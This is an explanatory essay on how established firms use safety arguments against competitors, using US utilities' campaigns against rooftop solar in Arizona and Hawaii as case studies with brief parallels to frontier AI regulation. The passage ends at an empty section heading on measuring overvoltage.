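# How established firms use safety and reliability arguments against new competitors: rooftop solar and frontier AI

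## How safety rules can protect established firms

Safety regulation sets conditions that a product, or the company selling it, must meet. Governments write such rules for drugs, banks, vehicles and electrical equipment, usually with advice from the companies that know the product best. Many of those companies are incumbents, firms already established in a market with customers and investments to protect. A rule that reduces a danger can also raise costs for an entrant, a newer firm or product that could take those customers away. Lawmakers who hear an incumbent's warning therefore have to weigh a safety claim from a firm with a financial interest in their decision.

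US electric utilities faced new competition from the early 2010s, when falling prices led more households to install solar panels. Utilities warned that too much rooftop solar could destabilise the grid, endanger line workers and push costs onto other customers, and they asked regulators for limits and new charges. Since 2023, the companies that train the most advanced artificial intelligence have warned governments that the technology could cause catastrophes, and have asked for rules that would also bind their competitors.

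A firm's request for a safety rule raises three questions that people often treat as one: whether the danger is real, whether the rule would reduce it, and who would gain from the rule. A rule can address a real danger poorly. To cut pollution from car exhaust, US regulators required catalytic converters, which work only with unleaded petrol. Unleaded cost more, so some drivers bought leaded to save money, which ruined the converters. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), judged that the result was more pollution than a slight change to the engines would have produced. A rule can also work and still give large firms an advantage. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has argued that requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective protects patients, but that large firms can afford to produce this proof far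 more easily than small innovators can.

### Capture, rivals' costs, and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. His reasoning starts from the government's power to compel, which no company has. An industry could use its influence to seek a cash subsidy, but that would attract new firms that claim a share of it. Limits on who may enter the market avoid this problem. The cost to each voter is small and hard to see, while each firm gains enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

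Stigler tested the idea on trucks. Around 1930 trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and by the early 1930s every state limited truck dimensions and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad. A truck wears out a road equally in both cases, so road protection cannot explain the difference. Across the states, Stigler found that weight limits for four-wheel trucks were about 2,900 pounds higher for each additional 100 miles in the average rail haul, as one would expect if railroads pressed hardest for limits where trucks threatened them most. Limits were also about 2,600 pounds higher for each additional ten percentage points of a state's highways that had a high-quality surface, though for six-wheel trucks the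 link with road quality was too weak to rely on. The limits therefore reflected both concern for the roads and the railroads' interest.

Economists now call this kind of influence regulatory capture, though Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes two definitions from Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the theory and evidence with an emphasis on utilities. The broad definition covers any effect of special interests on state action, while the narrow one covers regulated monopolies that end up manipulating the agencies meant to control them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, which Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* reproduces, is stricter. It requires that regulation turn away from the public interest consistently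 or repeatedly, and that the industry's own intent or action be the cause. The definitions share the idea that someone steers rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, so a rule that merely happens to suit an industry is not capture.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, also distinguish weak capture, where the rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where industry influence has used up the entire net benefit. Suppose a rule brings the public $100 million a year in avoided accidents and costs $60 million to follow. If industry influence wastes $25 million, the public is still $15 million ahead and should want to repair the rule. If it wastes $50 million, the public would be better off without the rule as it stands. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and they argue that firms now press for weaker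 rules more often than for barriers against newcomers.

The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) worried mainly that industry influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. An AI company that opposes a rule therefore deserves the same scrutiny as one that asks for it.

Stigler explained why firms seek rules, and Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a costly rule is profitable for a firm that has to follow it. A dominant firm can hurt smaller rivals by pricing below cost until they give up, but it loses money in the meantime. It can instead raise their costs. This can be profitable at once, even if no rival leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price rises. One way to do it is a mandatory product standard, which may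 shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Yandle recalls a much older example, in which London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to match the London dimensions.

A dominant firm profits from a standard that raises its costs when, at its old level of output, it can raise its price by more than its average cost has risen. Suppose a standard adds $1 to the incumbent's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2 as the rivals cut back. The incumbent then earns $1 more on every unit, though it can truthfully complain that the standard raised its costs. How far the price rises depends largely on whether buyers have alternatives. If they have none, the price rises by most of the rivals' extra cost, but if they can easily switch to something else, the strategy fails.

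Salop and Scheffman's example of unequal costs is a wage contract. In a 1968 analysis prompted by *Pennington*, a lawsuit against a US mining firm, the economist Oliver Williamson described an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt small, labour-intensive producers more than large, mechanised ones. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* traces research on the subject to that analysis. The strategy is hard to object to partly because few people would call higher pay for miners bad in itself.

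Yandle explained how such rules win public support. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing them. He illustrated the pattern with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supply the public argument by campaigning for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they remove the legal competition for a day. Regulators like the laws because they are easy to administer.

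The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI and cast safety advocates as the Baptists. That is an opinion about who plays which part in the coalition, and it does not settle whether the advocates are right about the risks. Alcohol does the same harm whether or not bootleggers profit from a Sunday ban on sales. A single company can also fill both roles if its researchers sincerely fear a danger and its sales department would welcome the rule they recommend.

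### One rule, two firms

Much of the protection that safety rules give established firms comes from costs that do not grow with the size of the firm. If a rule costs every company $20 million a year for testing, documentation, security staff and lawyers, a firm with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.2 per cent of its revenue and a firm with $50 million pays 40 per cent. If both earned a 10 per cent margin before the rule, the large firm's profit falls from $1 billion to $980 million, while the small firm's profit of $5 million becomes a loss of $15 million. The small firm will close, sell itself to a bigger company or leave the regulated part of the business. The rule might still be worth having, but it also leaves the large firm with one fewer competitor.

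Something similar happened when Mississippi passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. Dickinson reports that the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state and that Mastodon, another small rival of the large platforms, said it lacked the means to comply.

If the rule exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays its $20 million. The entrant now has a slight advantage.

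| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| $600 million | 3.3% of revenue | 3.3% of revenue |
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | nothing |

The rule can still put a firm the size of the one in the middle row at a disadvantage, because it pays about seventeen times as large a share of its revenue as the much larger firm it hopes to catch. Profit also drops at the threshold. A company with a 10 per cent margin that grows from $499 million to $500 million in revenue sees its profit fall from about $50 million to $30 million, and it has to reach roughly $700 million in revenue to recover the difference. A fee that rises gradually with revenue would avoid this, as would a phase-in.

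Small firms sometimes get better terms than an exemption. When the US government allocated rights to import cheap foreign oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Stigler took this as evidence that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Knowing that a rule spares small firms therefore helps a lawmaker see something about who gains from it, but not whether it works. If the exempt firms cause most of the danger, exempting them saves them the cost of complying but also removes most of the rule's protection.

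Both problems are acute in AI. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people who hold these parameters can remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power, and that the developer often cannot monitor what they do with it. A rule requiring developers to watch for misuse would therefore cost a company that runs its models on its own computers a moderate sum, while many open-weight developers could not comply however much they spent. Such a rule would respond to a real safety concern, but it would also put those developers at a competitive disadvantage.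 Ball also warns that a threshold fixed to the power of today's best models will cover smaller and smaller firms as the technology advances. He would rather regulate frontier companies as a whole than individual models.

### What self-interest does to a warning

A firm that gains from a rule may still be right about the danger. For example, a company that sells a substitute for a chemical may be right that the chemical is toxic. But the firm's interest in the rule affects how much an outsider can learn from its warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, and then hears a warning. The figures below are invented, and only the comparison between them matters.

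A listener might start by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. An independent scientist might warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 9 per cent of the time if it were not, so the scientist's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 71 per cent. An incumbent that would profit from a safety rule might give the same warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent. If the firm would give the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. It should fall below that only if the firm were more likely to warn of a false danger than a real one. Self-interest can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it is a poor reason to believe the opposite.

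The same arithmetic explains why costly signals are strong evidence. A costly signal is an action against a firm's own interests that it would be unlikely to take unless it believed its own warning. Suppose a firm stands to lose from a rule, and would ask for it half the time if the danger were real but only 2 per cent of the time if not. Its request should raise the estimated probability of danger to about 86 per cent. The exemption in the worked example therefore matters to more than small businesses, because a large company that supports a rule binding itself but not its smaller rivals gives up the advantage it would have had under a uniform rule. The company may have other reasons for its support, such as heading off a stricter law, so the signal is imperfect.

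Companies often know more than anyone else about their products, and regulators who ignored them would write worse rules. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty showing that in complex fields, a regulator pursuing the public interest can still make decisions that look favourable to industry, because only the industry has the information the regulator needs. Dickinson stresses that this dependence also allows dominant technology firms to present their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors built differently will struggle to adopt them. Experts with a stake in the rules may also describe dangers truthfully but mention only those whose remedies suit them.

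The other complication is that opponents also have a stake. Solar installers earn more if regulators find solar panels harmless, and companies that release open-weight models gain if governments decide these are safe to publish. Their denials of risk should be discounted for self-interest just as incumbents' warnings are. The same applies to accusations of capture, which are easy to make after the fact because every rule benefits somebody. Evidence that a firm benefited from a rule is not enough to prove capture. Historians had long blamed incumbent broadcasters for US regulators' 1927 decision not to open more of the radio spectrum, but Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

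### How utilities earn money, and what net metering does

The solar dispute turns on how US electric utilities earn their profits. A utility usually has a legal monopoly on delivering power in its area, and in exchange a state agency, the public utility commission, approves its prices. The commission adds up what the utility needs to collect in a year:

*required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)*

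A utility's rate base is the money it has put into lines, substations and, in many states, power plants, less what customers have already paid back through depreciation. A utility with a rate base of $5 billion and an allowed return of 7 per cent collects $350 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. It typically earns nothing on fuel, since it passes the cost through to customers. Its profit therefore grows mainly when it builds things. Solar panels that households buy add nothing to the rate base and may remove the need for a new plant.

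Most of these costs are fixed. Maintaining a power line, for instance, costs the same on a mild day as on a hot one. But household bills depend mostly on how much electricity people use, because older meters recorded only total consumption and commissions have kept the fixed monthly charge low so that small users can afford their bills and everyone has a reason to save power. For example, a utility with $600 million a year in fixed costs that sells 6 billion kilowatt-hours needs 10 cents from each kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If fuel adds 5 cents, the price is 15 cents. If sales then drop by 5 per cent, the utility collects $30 million less towards the same fixed costs. Unless the state has a mechanism to make up the difference, shareholders bear that loss until the commission resets the price, and then customers pay about half a cent more per kilowatt-hour.

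Net metering is a billing method that credits a solar household for the power it sends to the grid, usually at the retail price it pays for power. Without solar panels, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year might pay its utility $1,500. If it installs panels that generate 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year, it might use half of that as the panels produce it and export the other half, mostly around midday. It would then draw 7,000 kilowatt-hours from the grid in the evenings and at other times when the panels fall short. Under net metering, the 3,000 kilowatt-hours it exports are subtracted from the 7,000 it draws, so it pays for 4,000, or $600.

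The household saves $900, while the utility saves $300 on fuel. The remaining $600 used to go towards the grid, and utilities argue that their other customers end up paying it, an effect known as the cost shift. Supporters of solar reply that panels also spare the utility some spending on lines and power plants, which the $300 doesn't include, so the real gap depends on how much of that spending the panels avoid.

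## What US utilities said about rooftop solar in private and in public

In January 2013 the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned US utilities, published *Disruptive Challenges*, a study by Peter Kind of the firm Energy Infrastructure Advocates. It examined what rooftop solar and similar technologies could do to utilities' finances, and dealt largely with how investors would react once they noticed the threat. The institute added a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own or its members', so the study shows what the industry chose to publish and read, but not an agreed policy.

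Kind counted 200,000 customers with their own solar panels in 2011, less than 1 per cent of the retail electricity market, and thought utilities could absorb the effect without anyone noticing. The trend worried him more. The price of panels had dropped from $3.80 a watt in 2008 to $0.86 in mid-2012, and solar could already compete wherever electricity cost 15 cents a kilowatt-hour or more, about 16 per cent of the US market. Solar companies expected that share to reach 33 per cent by 2017. Because utilities recover the cost of their equipment over 30 years or more, Kind wanted regulators to act before the losses appeared in company accounts.

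Kind estimated that if utilities lost 10 per cent of their load to these technologies, and other customers bore the whole subsidy, those customers' rates would rise by 20 per cent or more. He did not show his calculation. Spreading the same fixed costs over 10 per cent fewer kilowatt-hours raises the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour by about 11 per cent, so his estimate must depend on a further assumption that he did not state.

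The rate increase was the first step in what Kind called a "vicious cycle". Higher rates make solar panels a better buy, so more households install them, and the utility sells less electricity and asks for another increase. Investors who see this happening demand a higher return, which pushes rates up again. In the worst case, few customers would be left to pay for the network. Graffy and Kihm (2014) examined this "death spiral" thesis in a law journal and took the risks seriously, but did not think collapse was certain. Kind himself gave one reason for doubt, which was that most solar households still need the grid at night and use it to sell their surplus, whereas people who buy a mobile phone can give up their landline. He therefore thought the immediate problem was how utilities charged for the grid.

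He therefore wanted every customer in every state to pay a fixed monthly charge, and he wanted net metering revised so that utilities would buy solar households' surplus at a market price instead of the retail price. Later, he said, states might charge customers who installed their own generation or left the grid for equipment that the remaining customers could no longer pay off. He also suggested that utilities might own rooftop systems and earn a return on them.

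Kind did not warn of injured line workers or unstable voltage. He treated connecting and backing up solar panels as costs, and by safety he meant the safety of utilities as an investment. He argued that households without solar were subsidising those with it, but this worried him partly because of the risk to investors. He expected the households paying the subsidy to object eventually, and politicians to stop utilities from recovering their costs.

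### The board presentation and the campaign in the states

The institute's board had heard much of this four months earlier, in September 2012, when David Owens, an executive vice president of the institute, presented slides about the changing grid to utility chief executives at a resort in Colorado Springs. Owens listed "declining retail sales", a "loss of customers" and "potential obsolescence" among the possible results of more rooftop solar. The slides also proposed "focused outreach" to state legislatures, regulators and sympathetic consumer groups. The Energy and Policy Institute, a pro-solar group, obtained the slides and gave them to The Washington Post. The Post's March 2015 story was reprinted in West Hawaii Today as *Utilities, sensing threat, put squeeze on booming solar-roof industry*.

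When the Post asked about the campaign, Owens replied, "It's not about profits; it's about protecting customers." Elsner, the Energy and Policy Institute's founder, responded with another of Owens's slides, on which Owens had written, "How do you grow earnings in this environment?" In *Edison Electric Institute Strategy Documents Behind Utilities’ Campaign Against Solar*, Elsner took this as proof that utilities cared about profits and not about their customers. The claim that they cared about profits is well supported, but it does not follow that they didn't care about customers, because lost sales cost a utility's shareholders first and its customers later.

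According to the trade publication Utility Dive, Owens also told the executives that the industry accepted customers' solar panels and similar equipment, but wanted them connected in a way that kept the grid reliable, treated all customers fairly and protected "the safety of the public and utility employees". This is weak evidence that the executives believed the safety argument. It would be odd to rehearse a pure pretext in a closed meeting, but the statement reads like a prepared public position, which they would have needed to learn before lobbying state governments.

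Over the next two years, legislators in nearly two dozen states introduced bills to ban net metering or make it more expensive. Some nearly copied a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative nonprofit that drafts laws for state politicians. Most of the bills failed, even in Republican states such as Indiana and Utah, where free-market conservatives and churches with rooftop solar panels opposed them. It is hard to tell whether utility donations influenced a later Indiana bill. Green Building Advisor's *Lobbying Helps Slow the Growth of Rooftop Solar* reported that the state's five investor-owned utilities had given $3 million to mostly Republican candidates over four election cycles. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Brandt Hershman, said the donations had not influenced his position.

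Utilities did better with the commissions that set electricity prices. Wisconsin's commission approved a solar surcharge in 2014, and New Mexico's largest utility asked for one of up to $35 a month. The argument was mostly about fairness, and utility officials in some states enlisted minority groups to argue that solar panels hurt the poor by raising everyone else's rates. These groups may have believed this even if a utility asked them to say it. Staff at Arizona's commission thought that solar panels might be more common in wealthier areas, because they cost a lot up front, leasing companies check credit scores, and households that use the most power save the most.

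Utilities also pointed out that they were building more solar power than anyone else. Their large solar farms produced nearly 60 per cent of US solar electricity, and Owens called the industry "pro-solar". Utilities would have reason to prefer their own farms to household panels because only the farms add to their rate base, but large farms also produce cheaper electricity, which would explain the preference equally well.

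### Arizona Public Service asks for a change

Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest utility, had about 900 rooftop systems on its network in January 2009 and more than 18,000 by June 2013, with 500 more added each month. In July 2013 it asked the Arizona Corporation Commission, which sets its prices, to change how it charged new solar customers. It estimated that each solar household shifted about $1,000 a year onto other customers, or $18 million in all. The commission's *Decision No. 74202* (2013) records APS's assurance that it was concerned with fairness to customers, not its own lost revenue.

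The commission's staff found two problems with that assurance. First, the utility's basic rates could not change until its next general price review. Until then, other customers were paying for panels that households had installed since 2010 only through a small surcharge, which APS collected for sales it lost to solar and energy-saving programmes. The surcharge came to 39 cents a month for a typical household, and APS would bear whatever it did not cover. Second, both of the changes APS proposed would have brought in extra revenue, and it had not said how it would return this money to the customers it wanted to protect.

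APS proposed two options to the commission. Under the first, new solar customers could keep net metering but would have to accept a tariff with a demand charge, which is based on the most power a household draws at any one time. Under the second, they would buy all their electricity at the usual price and receive a credit, at about the wholesale price, for everything their panels produced. The staff calculated how each option would affect a typical household with a 6.4-kilowatt system. The last two rows of the table apply the commission's own figures to the same household.

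| Arrangement | Average monthly bill | Monthly saving from solar |
|---|---|---|
| No solar panels | $196 | – |
| Solar, existing net metering | $62 | $134 |
| Solar, net metering with APS's demand tariff | $120 | $76 |
| Solar, APS's wholesale-price credit | $161 | $35 |
| Solar, charge of $3.00 per kilowatt | about $81 | about $115 |
| Solar, charge of $0.70 per kilowatt | about $66 | about $129 |

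Under the APS proposals, this household would have paid about $58 or $99 a month more than under the existing rules. The state's Residential Utility Consumer Office, which represents household customers, estimated that each solar customer shifted between $21 and $50 a month in costs onto others. APS's request was in line with its own estimate of that shift, which works out at $83 a month, but was well above the consumer office's.

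APS was open about some of the consequences, telling the commission that either change could slow the installation of rooftop panels. If the state wanted to encourage rooftop solar, APS suggested paying cash incentives up front so that people could see the subsidy. It also proposed keeping existing solar customers on their old terms for up to 20 years.

The staff advised the commission to reject both options and wait for the next price review. They also suggested an interim charge, on the principle that other customers should pay no more for a neighbour's solar power than APS would pay a large solar farm. At a retail price of 12.5 cents a kilowatt-hour and a solar farm price of 10 cents, the 10,502 kilowatt-hours that a 6.4-kilowatt system produces in a year cost about $263 more than the same power from a farm, or $3.42 a month for each kilowatt of panels.

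In November 2013 the commissioners rejected both of APS's proposals but accepted that solar households were shifting costs onto others, a finding that later research has disputed and refined. They judged a charge of $3.00 per kilowatt a month to be reasonable but adopted $0.70, or $4.90 a month for a 7-kilowatt system. Commissioner Gary Pierce, who voted against the decision, described the lower figure as a compromise between solar companies and the consumer office, and calculated that it dealt with less than a tenth of the problem. Brenda Burns also dissented because she thought the charge was too low. She gave particular weight to the consumer office's estimate because its consultant had worked for rooftop solar interests immediately before. That background gave him reason to find no cost shift, so the fact that he found one made his estimate much better evidence than the utility's.

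APS persuaded its regulator that the problem existed but did not get the remedy it wanted. The commission set the charge at less than a quarter of the amount it had just called reasonable, which a commission under the utility's control would hardly have done.

### The advertisements

While the commission was considering the request, television advertisements attacked net metering. One showed a man bringing his own bowl of ice cream to an ice-cream truck and taking toppings without paying, so the vendor raised prices for the children in the queue. The 60 Plus Association, a conservative group for older Americans based in Virginia, ran some of the advertisements. Prosper, an Arizona nonprofit founded by a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, ran others.

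When journalists asked whether APS was behind the groups, it replied, "We have not contributed any funding to 60 Plus", according to PV Tech's *Whose hand is at work in Arizona solar subsidy attacks?* APS called it a coincidence that the groups had joined the fight. In October it admitted that it had given money to both, and Mother Jones' *Power Company Comes Clean* reported that the payments had gone through a political consultant, Sean Noble. APS would not say how much it had paid. The Arizona Republic, quoted in Blog for Arizona's *‘Kochtopus’ dark money and Arizona solar energy*, put the cost of the television advertisements at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

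In Phoenix New Times' *APS Didn't Mean to Lie to New Times*, APS spokesman Jim McDonald said that the denial had been a mistake and that he had not meant to lie. He said a colleague had given him the wrong information, but he could not remember who. Neither the admission nor this explanation shows who at APS decided to keep the payments quiet. But APS routed the payments through a consultant to two nonprofits and then denied them, which is strong evidence that somebody there preferred the public not to know.

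APS defended the spending itself, arguing that solar companies had started a political battle and that it owed its customers a response. Greentech Media's *Arizona Utility Funds Solar Smear Campaign, Saying It Is ‘Obligated to Fight’* quoted its spokesman as saying, "We are obligated to fight." Solar companies were also campaigning, and Pierce complained in his dissent that every side was willing to spend heavily for public support. Prosper denied that it had been set up for APS, and its founder said he had taken up net metering independently of any donation. Sheppard (2013), in *AZ Commissioner Probes Utility's Secret Funding Of Anti-Solar Campaign*, reported that Commissioner Robert Burns then asked both APS and the solar providers how much money and staff time they had put into lobbying and publicity. APS denied using money from its customers' bills.

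The secrecy matters because people treat agreement between independent sources as evidence. In the earlier example, an interested firm's warning raised a listener's estimate of a danger from 20 to about 27 per cent. If a group that seems as independent as the scientist in that example then agrees, the estimate should rise to about 79 per cent. If the listener later learns that the firm paid the group to speak, the estimate should return to about 27 per cent, because both warnings came from the firm. These figures are invented, as before, but they illustrate why a company might pay to put somebody else's name on an advertisement.

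The payments give no reason to think the claim itself is false, so they do not justify going below 27 per cent. When the commission found that costs were shifting, it had its staff's analysis and did not rely on the advertisements. However, the staff took their figure of $800 to $1,000 a year per solar customer from data that APS supplied. A false denial justifies closer checks on numbers that only the company can produce, which is why the consumer office's separate calculation was valuable.

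### Salt River Project's solar charge

Salt River Project (SRP), which supplies electricity to most of the Phoenix area, did not need the commission's approval to raise prices because it is a political subdivision of the state and its own board sets its rates. In February 2015 the board voted to charge new solar customers about $50 a month more. About 500 people filled the hearing room, many of them solar customers who opposed the plan.

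Four customers sued SRP in 2019. According to pv magazine USA's *Appeals court ruling on anti-solar rates in Arizona* (2022), their bills had gone up by an average of $600 a year. They alleged that the new plan charged solar customers up to 65 per cent more for electricity, while other customers' rates rose by about 3.9 per cent, and that applications for solar systems then fell by between 50 and 96 per cent. They also alleged that SRP had earlier tried to enter the solar business and had ended its customer incentives when that effort faltered. They argued that SRP had designed the plan to eliminate a competitor, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolisation.

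The trial court dismissed the case, partly because it reasoned that higher SRP electricity prices would encourage people to invest in alternatives. The US Department of Justice's antitrust division backed the customers on appeal in its *Brief for the United States of America as Amicus Curiae* (2020). In January 2022, the federal appeals court for the western states revived the antitrust claims in *Ellis v. Salt River Project Agricultural Improvement and Power District* (Justia, 2022).

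Courts usually refuse antitrust challenges to prices that a regulator has approved, but the judges noted that SRP had filed its rates only with itself. SRP also couldn't claim to be carrying out state policy, because Arizona had declared that it preferred competition in electricity supply. Federal law protected SRP from paying damages because it is a local government body, but a court could still have ordered it to drop the plan.

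The judges had to assume at this stage that the complaint was true, so their opinion does not establish the 65 per cent increase or the fall in applications. Nobody tested those figures at trial. The parties settled, and a federal judge approved the dismissal in early 2023, as Law360 reported under the heading *Ellis et al v. Salt River Project Agricultural Improvement and Power District* (2019).

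Even a 96 per cent fall would not settle whether the charge was unfair. If net metering had been overpaying solar households, a correct price would also have put many people off buying panels. The useful comparison is between the $50 charge and what it cost SRP to serve a solar customer, minus what the panels saved it. SRP also doesn't fit well with the theory that utilities opposed solar to enrich shareholders, because it has none, though it did have power plants to pay for and customers to keep.

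### Arizona's rules after 2015

Over the following years Arizona adopted much of what Kind had recommended in 2013. The commission decided to end net metering for new customers across the state. In 2017 APS and solar companies agreed that the utility would buy new customers' surplus power at a separate export rate, initially 12.9 cents a kilowatt-hour. PV Tech's *Arizona Public Service and solar industry reach long-anticipated rate case settlement* compared this with a retail price of around 13 to 14 cents and reported that the export rate would fall by 10 per cent a year. Existing solar customers could keep net metering for 20 years.

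The commission applied the same policy to Tucson Electric Power in 2018, setting a first export rate of 9.64 cents based on the cost of power from solar farms (KJZZ, 2018). After seven consecutive annual cuts, APS's rate was 5.5 cents, according to PV Tech's *ACC cuts Arizona solar export rate by 10%*.

APS also won a larger charge for solar households. It told reporters to expect the price increase that the commission approved in 2024 to raise monthly bills by $10 to $12 for residential customers generally and by as much as $15 for those with solar panels (pv magazine, 2024). The Arizona Court of Appeals struck down the additional solar charge in June 2026 (Casey, 2026). In late October it refused requests from APS and the commission to reconsider, according to Vote Solar, an advocacy group that opposed the charge (Lozano, 2026). The judges found that the commission had violated due process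 in reaching its decision, but they did not decide whether solar households pay too little for the grid.

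## Hawaii's limit on rooftop solar and the tests that lifted it

Arizona's dispute was mostly about money, but Hawaii's main utility restricted rooftop solar because it said the panels were becoming dangerous. Engineers then measured the danger in a laboratory. Hawaiian Electric (HECO) and its two sister companies supply 95 per cent of the state's population. Hawaii had the highest electricity prices in the country, in large part because these companies relied heavily on imported oil, according to the US Energy Information Administration's article *Hawaii’s electric system is changing with rooftop solar growth* (2015). These prices and a state tax credit made panels a very good purchase. The three companies' grids had about 5,100 solar systems in 2010 and 40,000 in 2013, according to *High Penetration of Distributed Solar PV Generation* (2014), a presentation on lessons from Hawaii.

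On 6 September 2013 Hawaiian Electric told solar contractors on Oahu, where about 80 per cent of the state's people live, that most small systems would need its permission to connect. If the solar capacity on a neighbourhood's circuit had reached 100 per cent of the circuit's minimum daytime load (its lowest total demand during daylight hours), the company could require an engineering study, and residents would have to pay for any grid upgrades required as a result. EnergyTrend (2013) reported that this relaxed the previous threshold for a study, which was 75 per cent, but customers noticed the new need for permission more. As many as 700 were installing panels at the time, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HECO helps PV customers caught in interconnection limbo*.

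William Walker and Mi Chong Walker had spent $35,000 on panels that sat unused on their roof for nearly three months, while they paid $300 a month on the loan and $250 for electricity. William Walker said in Scientific American's *A Solar Boom So Successful, It's Been Halted* that he thought the policy was "purely profit-motivated". The company's spokesman, Peter Rosegg, replied, "We can't allow circuits to become dangerous." Oahu issued 1,246 solar permits that October, about half as many as a year earlier. Utility Dive later reported that about 3,000 solar installers had left the business.

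Hawaiian Electric still approved almost 11,000 systems across its islands in 2014, although people often call this episode a moratorium. The halt applied to crowded circuits. By 2014 the company was using a limit of 120 per cent of minimum daytime load, and 101 of Oahu's 416 circuits were above it. On 22 October 2014 at least 5,176 customers were waiting for approval, according to the Hawaii Public Utilities Commission (PUC) order *Instituting a Proceeding to Investigate Distributed Energy Resource Policies* (2015). Hawaiian Electric counted 2,749 of them on Oahu circuits above the limit.

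### What happens when the breaker opens

A circuit is a line that leaves a substation and serves a neighbourhood. A breaker can cut off the whole circuit, and fuses further along can cut off part of it. Solar panels feed the circuit through an inverter, which converts their direct current into the alternating current the grid uses.

Suppose the panels on a circuit produce 1.2 megawatts at noon, while the homes on it use 1 megawatt. The remaining 0.2 megawatts flow out through the substation to customers elsewhere. If a fault then opens the breaker, the surplus can no longer leave the circuit. For a moment the inverters keep producing the same current, all of it now flowing through the appliances on the circuit, and the voltage rises until the inverters' protection detects the problem and shuts them off. Engineers call this load rejection overvoltage, a type of transient overvoltage that follows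 a sudden loss of demand. The spike can damage the utility's equipment and electronics in people's homes, including homes without solar panels.

The ratio of solar output to remaining demand determines how high the voltage would go if nothing shut the inverters off. If the appliances behave like a fixed resistance, then

*voltage ÷ normal voltage = G ÷ L, if the inverters hold their current constant*

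*voltage ÷ normal voltage = √(G ÷ L), if they hold their power constant*

where G is the solar output and L is the demand left on the circuit. The table applies this to a circuit with a minimum daytime load of 1 megawatt and solar systems of 5 kilowatts each, at a moment when the panels are at full output and demand is at its minimum.

| Limit, as a share of minimum daytime load | Solar capacity allowed | Number of homes with solar | Surplus leaving the circuit | Voltage without any shut-off, as a multiple of normal |
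|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 MW | 150 | none | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| 100% | 1.0 MW | 200 | none | 1.0 |
| 120% | 1.2 MW | 240 | 0.2 MW | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 250% | 2.5 MW | 500 | 1.5 MW | 1.6 to 2.5 |

At a limit of 120 per cent, the 241st household would need a study. The limit is based on minimum daytime demand because the danger is greatest on a mild, sunny day when few people are at home. Demand may be lower at night, but the panels produce nothing then. The ratio for the whole circuit is only a rough guide, because a blown fuse could isolate one street with many panels and little demand, where the ratio might be far higher.

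The calculation leaves out the shut-off, and in 2013 utility engineers didn't know how well it worked. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded largely by utilities, described their position in *Three-Phase Inverters and Short-Duration Grid Overvoltages* (2014). Engineers had decades of experience with rotating generators, which can cause dangerous overvoltages, but few tools for predicting what an inverter would do in the first thousandths of a second, so they leaned towards caution. They also had an incentive to be cautious, since a utility gets the blame for burnt-out refrigerators, while installers and homeowners pay for a delay.

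This is a reasonable explanation for a temporary limit, but it doesn't excuse the company's failure to explain itself. In April 2014 the commission accepted that the technical challenges were real but found that the companies' lack of transparency and slow release of technical information were feeding public distrust (Hawaii PUC, *Docket No. 2012-0036, Integrated Resource Planning, Decision and Order No. 32052*, 2014). It ordered the companies to monitor crowded circuits for actual safety problems, publish a clear queue, and produce a plan for connecting much more solar. According to the September presentation on Hawaii's experience, people still did not understand the technical basis for the concerns and generally thought the utilities were protecting their monopoly.

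### Measuring the spike

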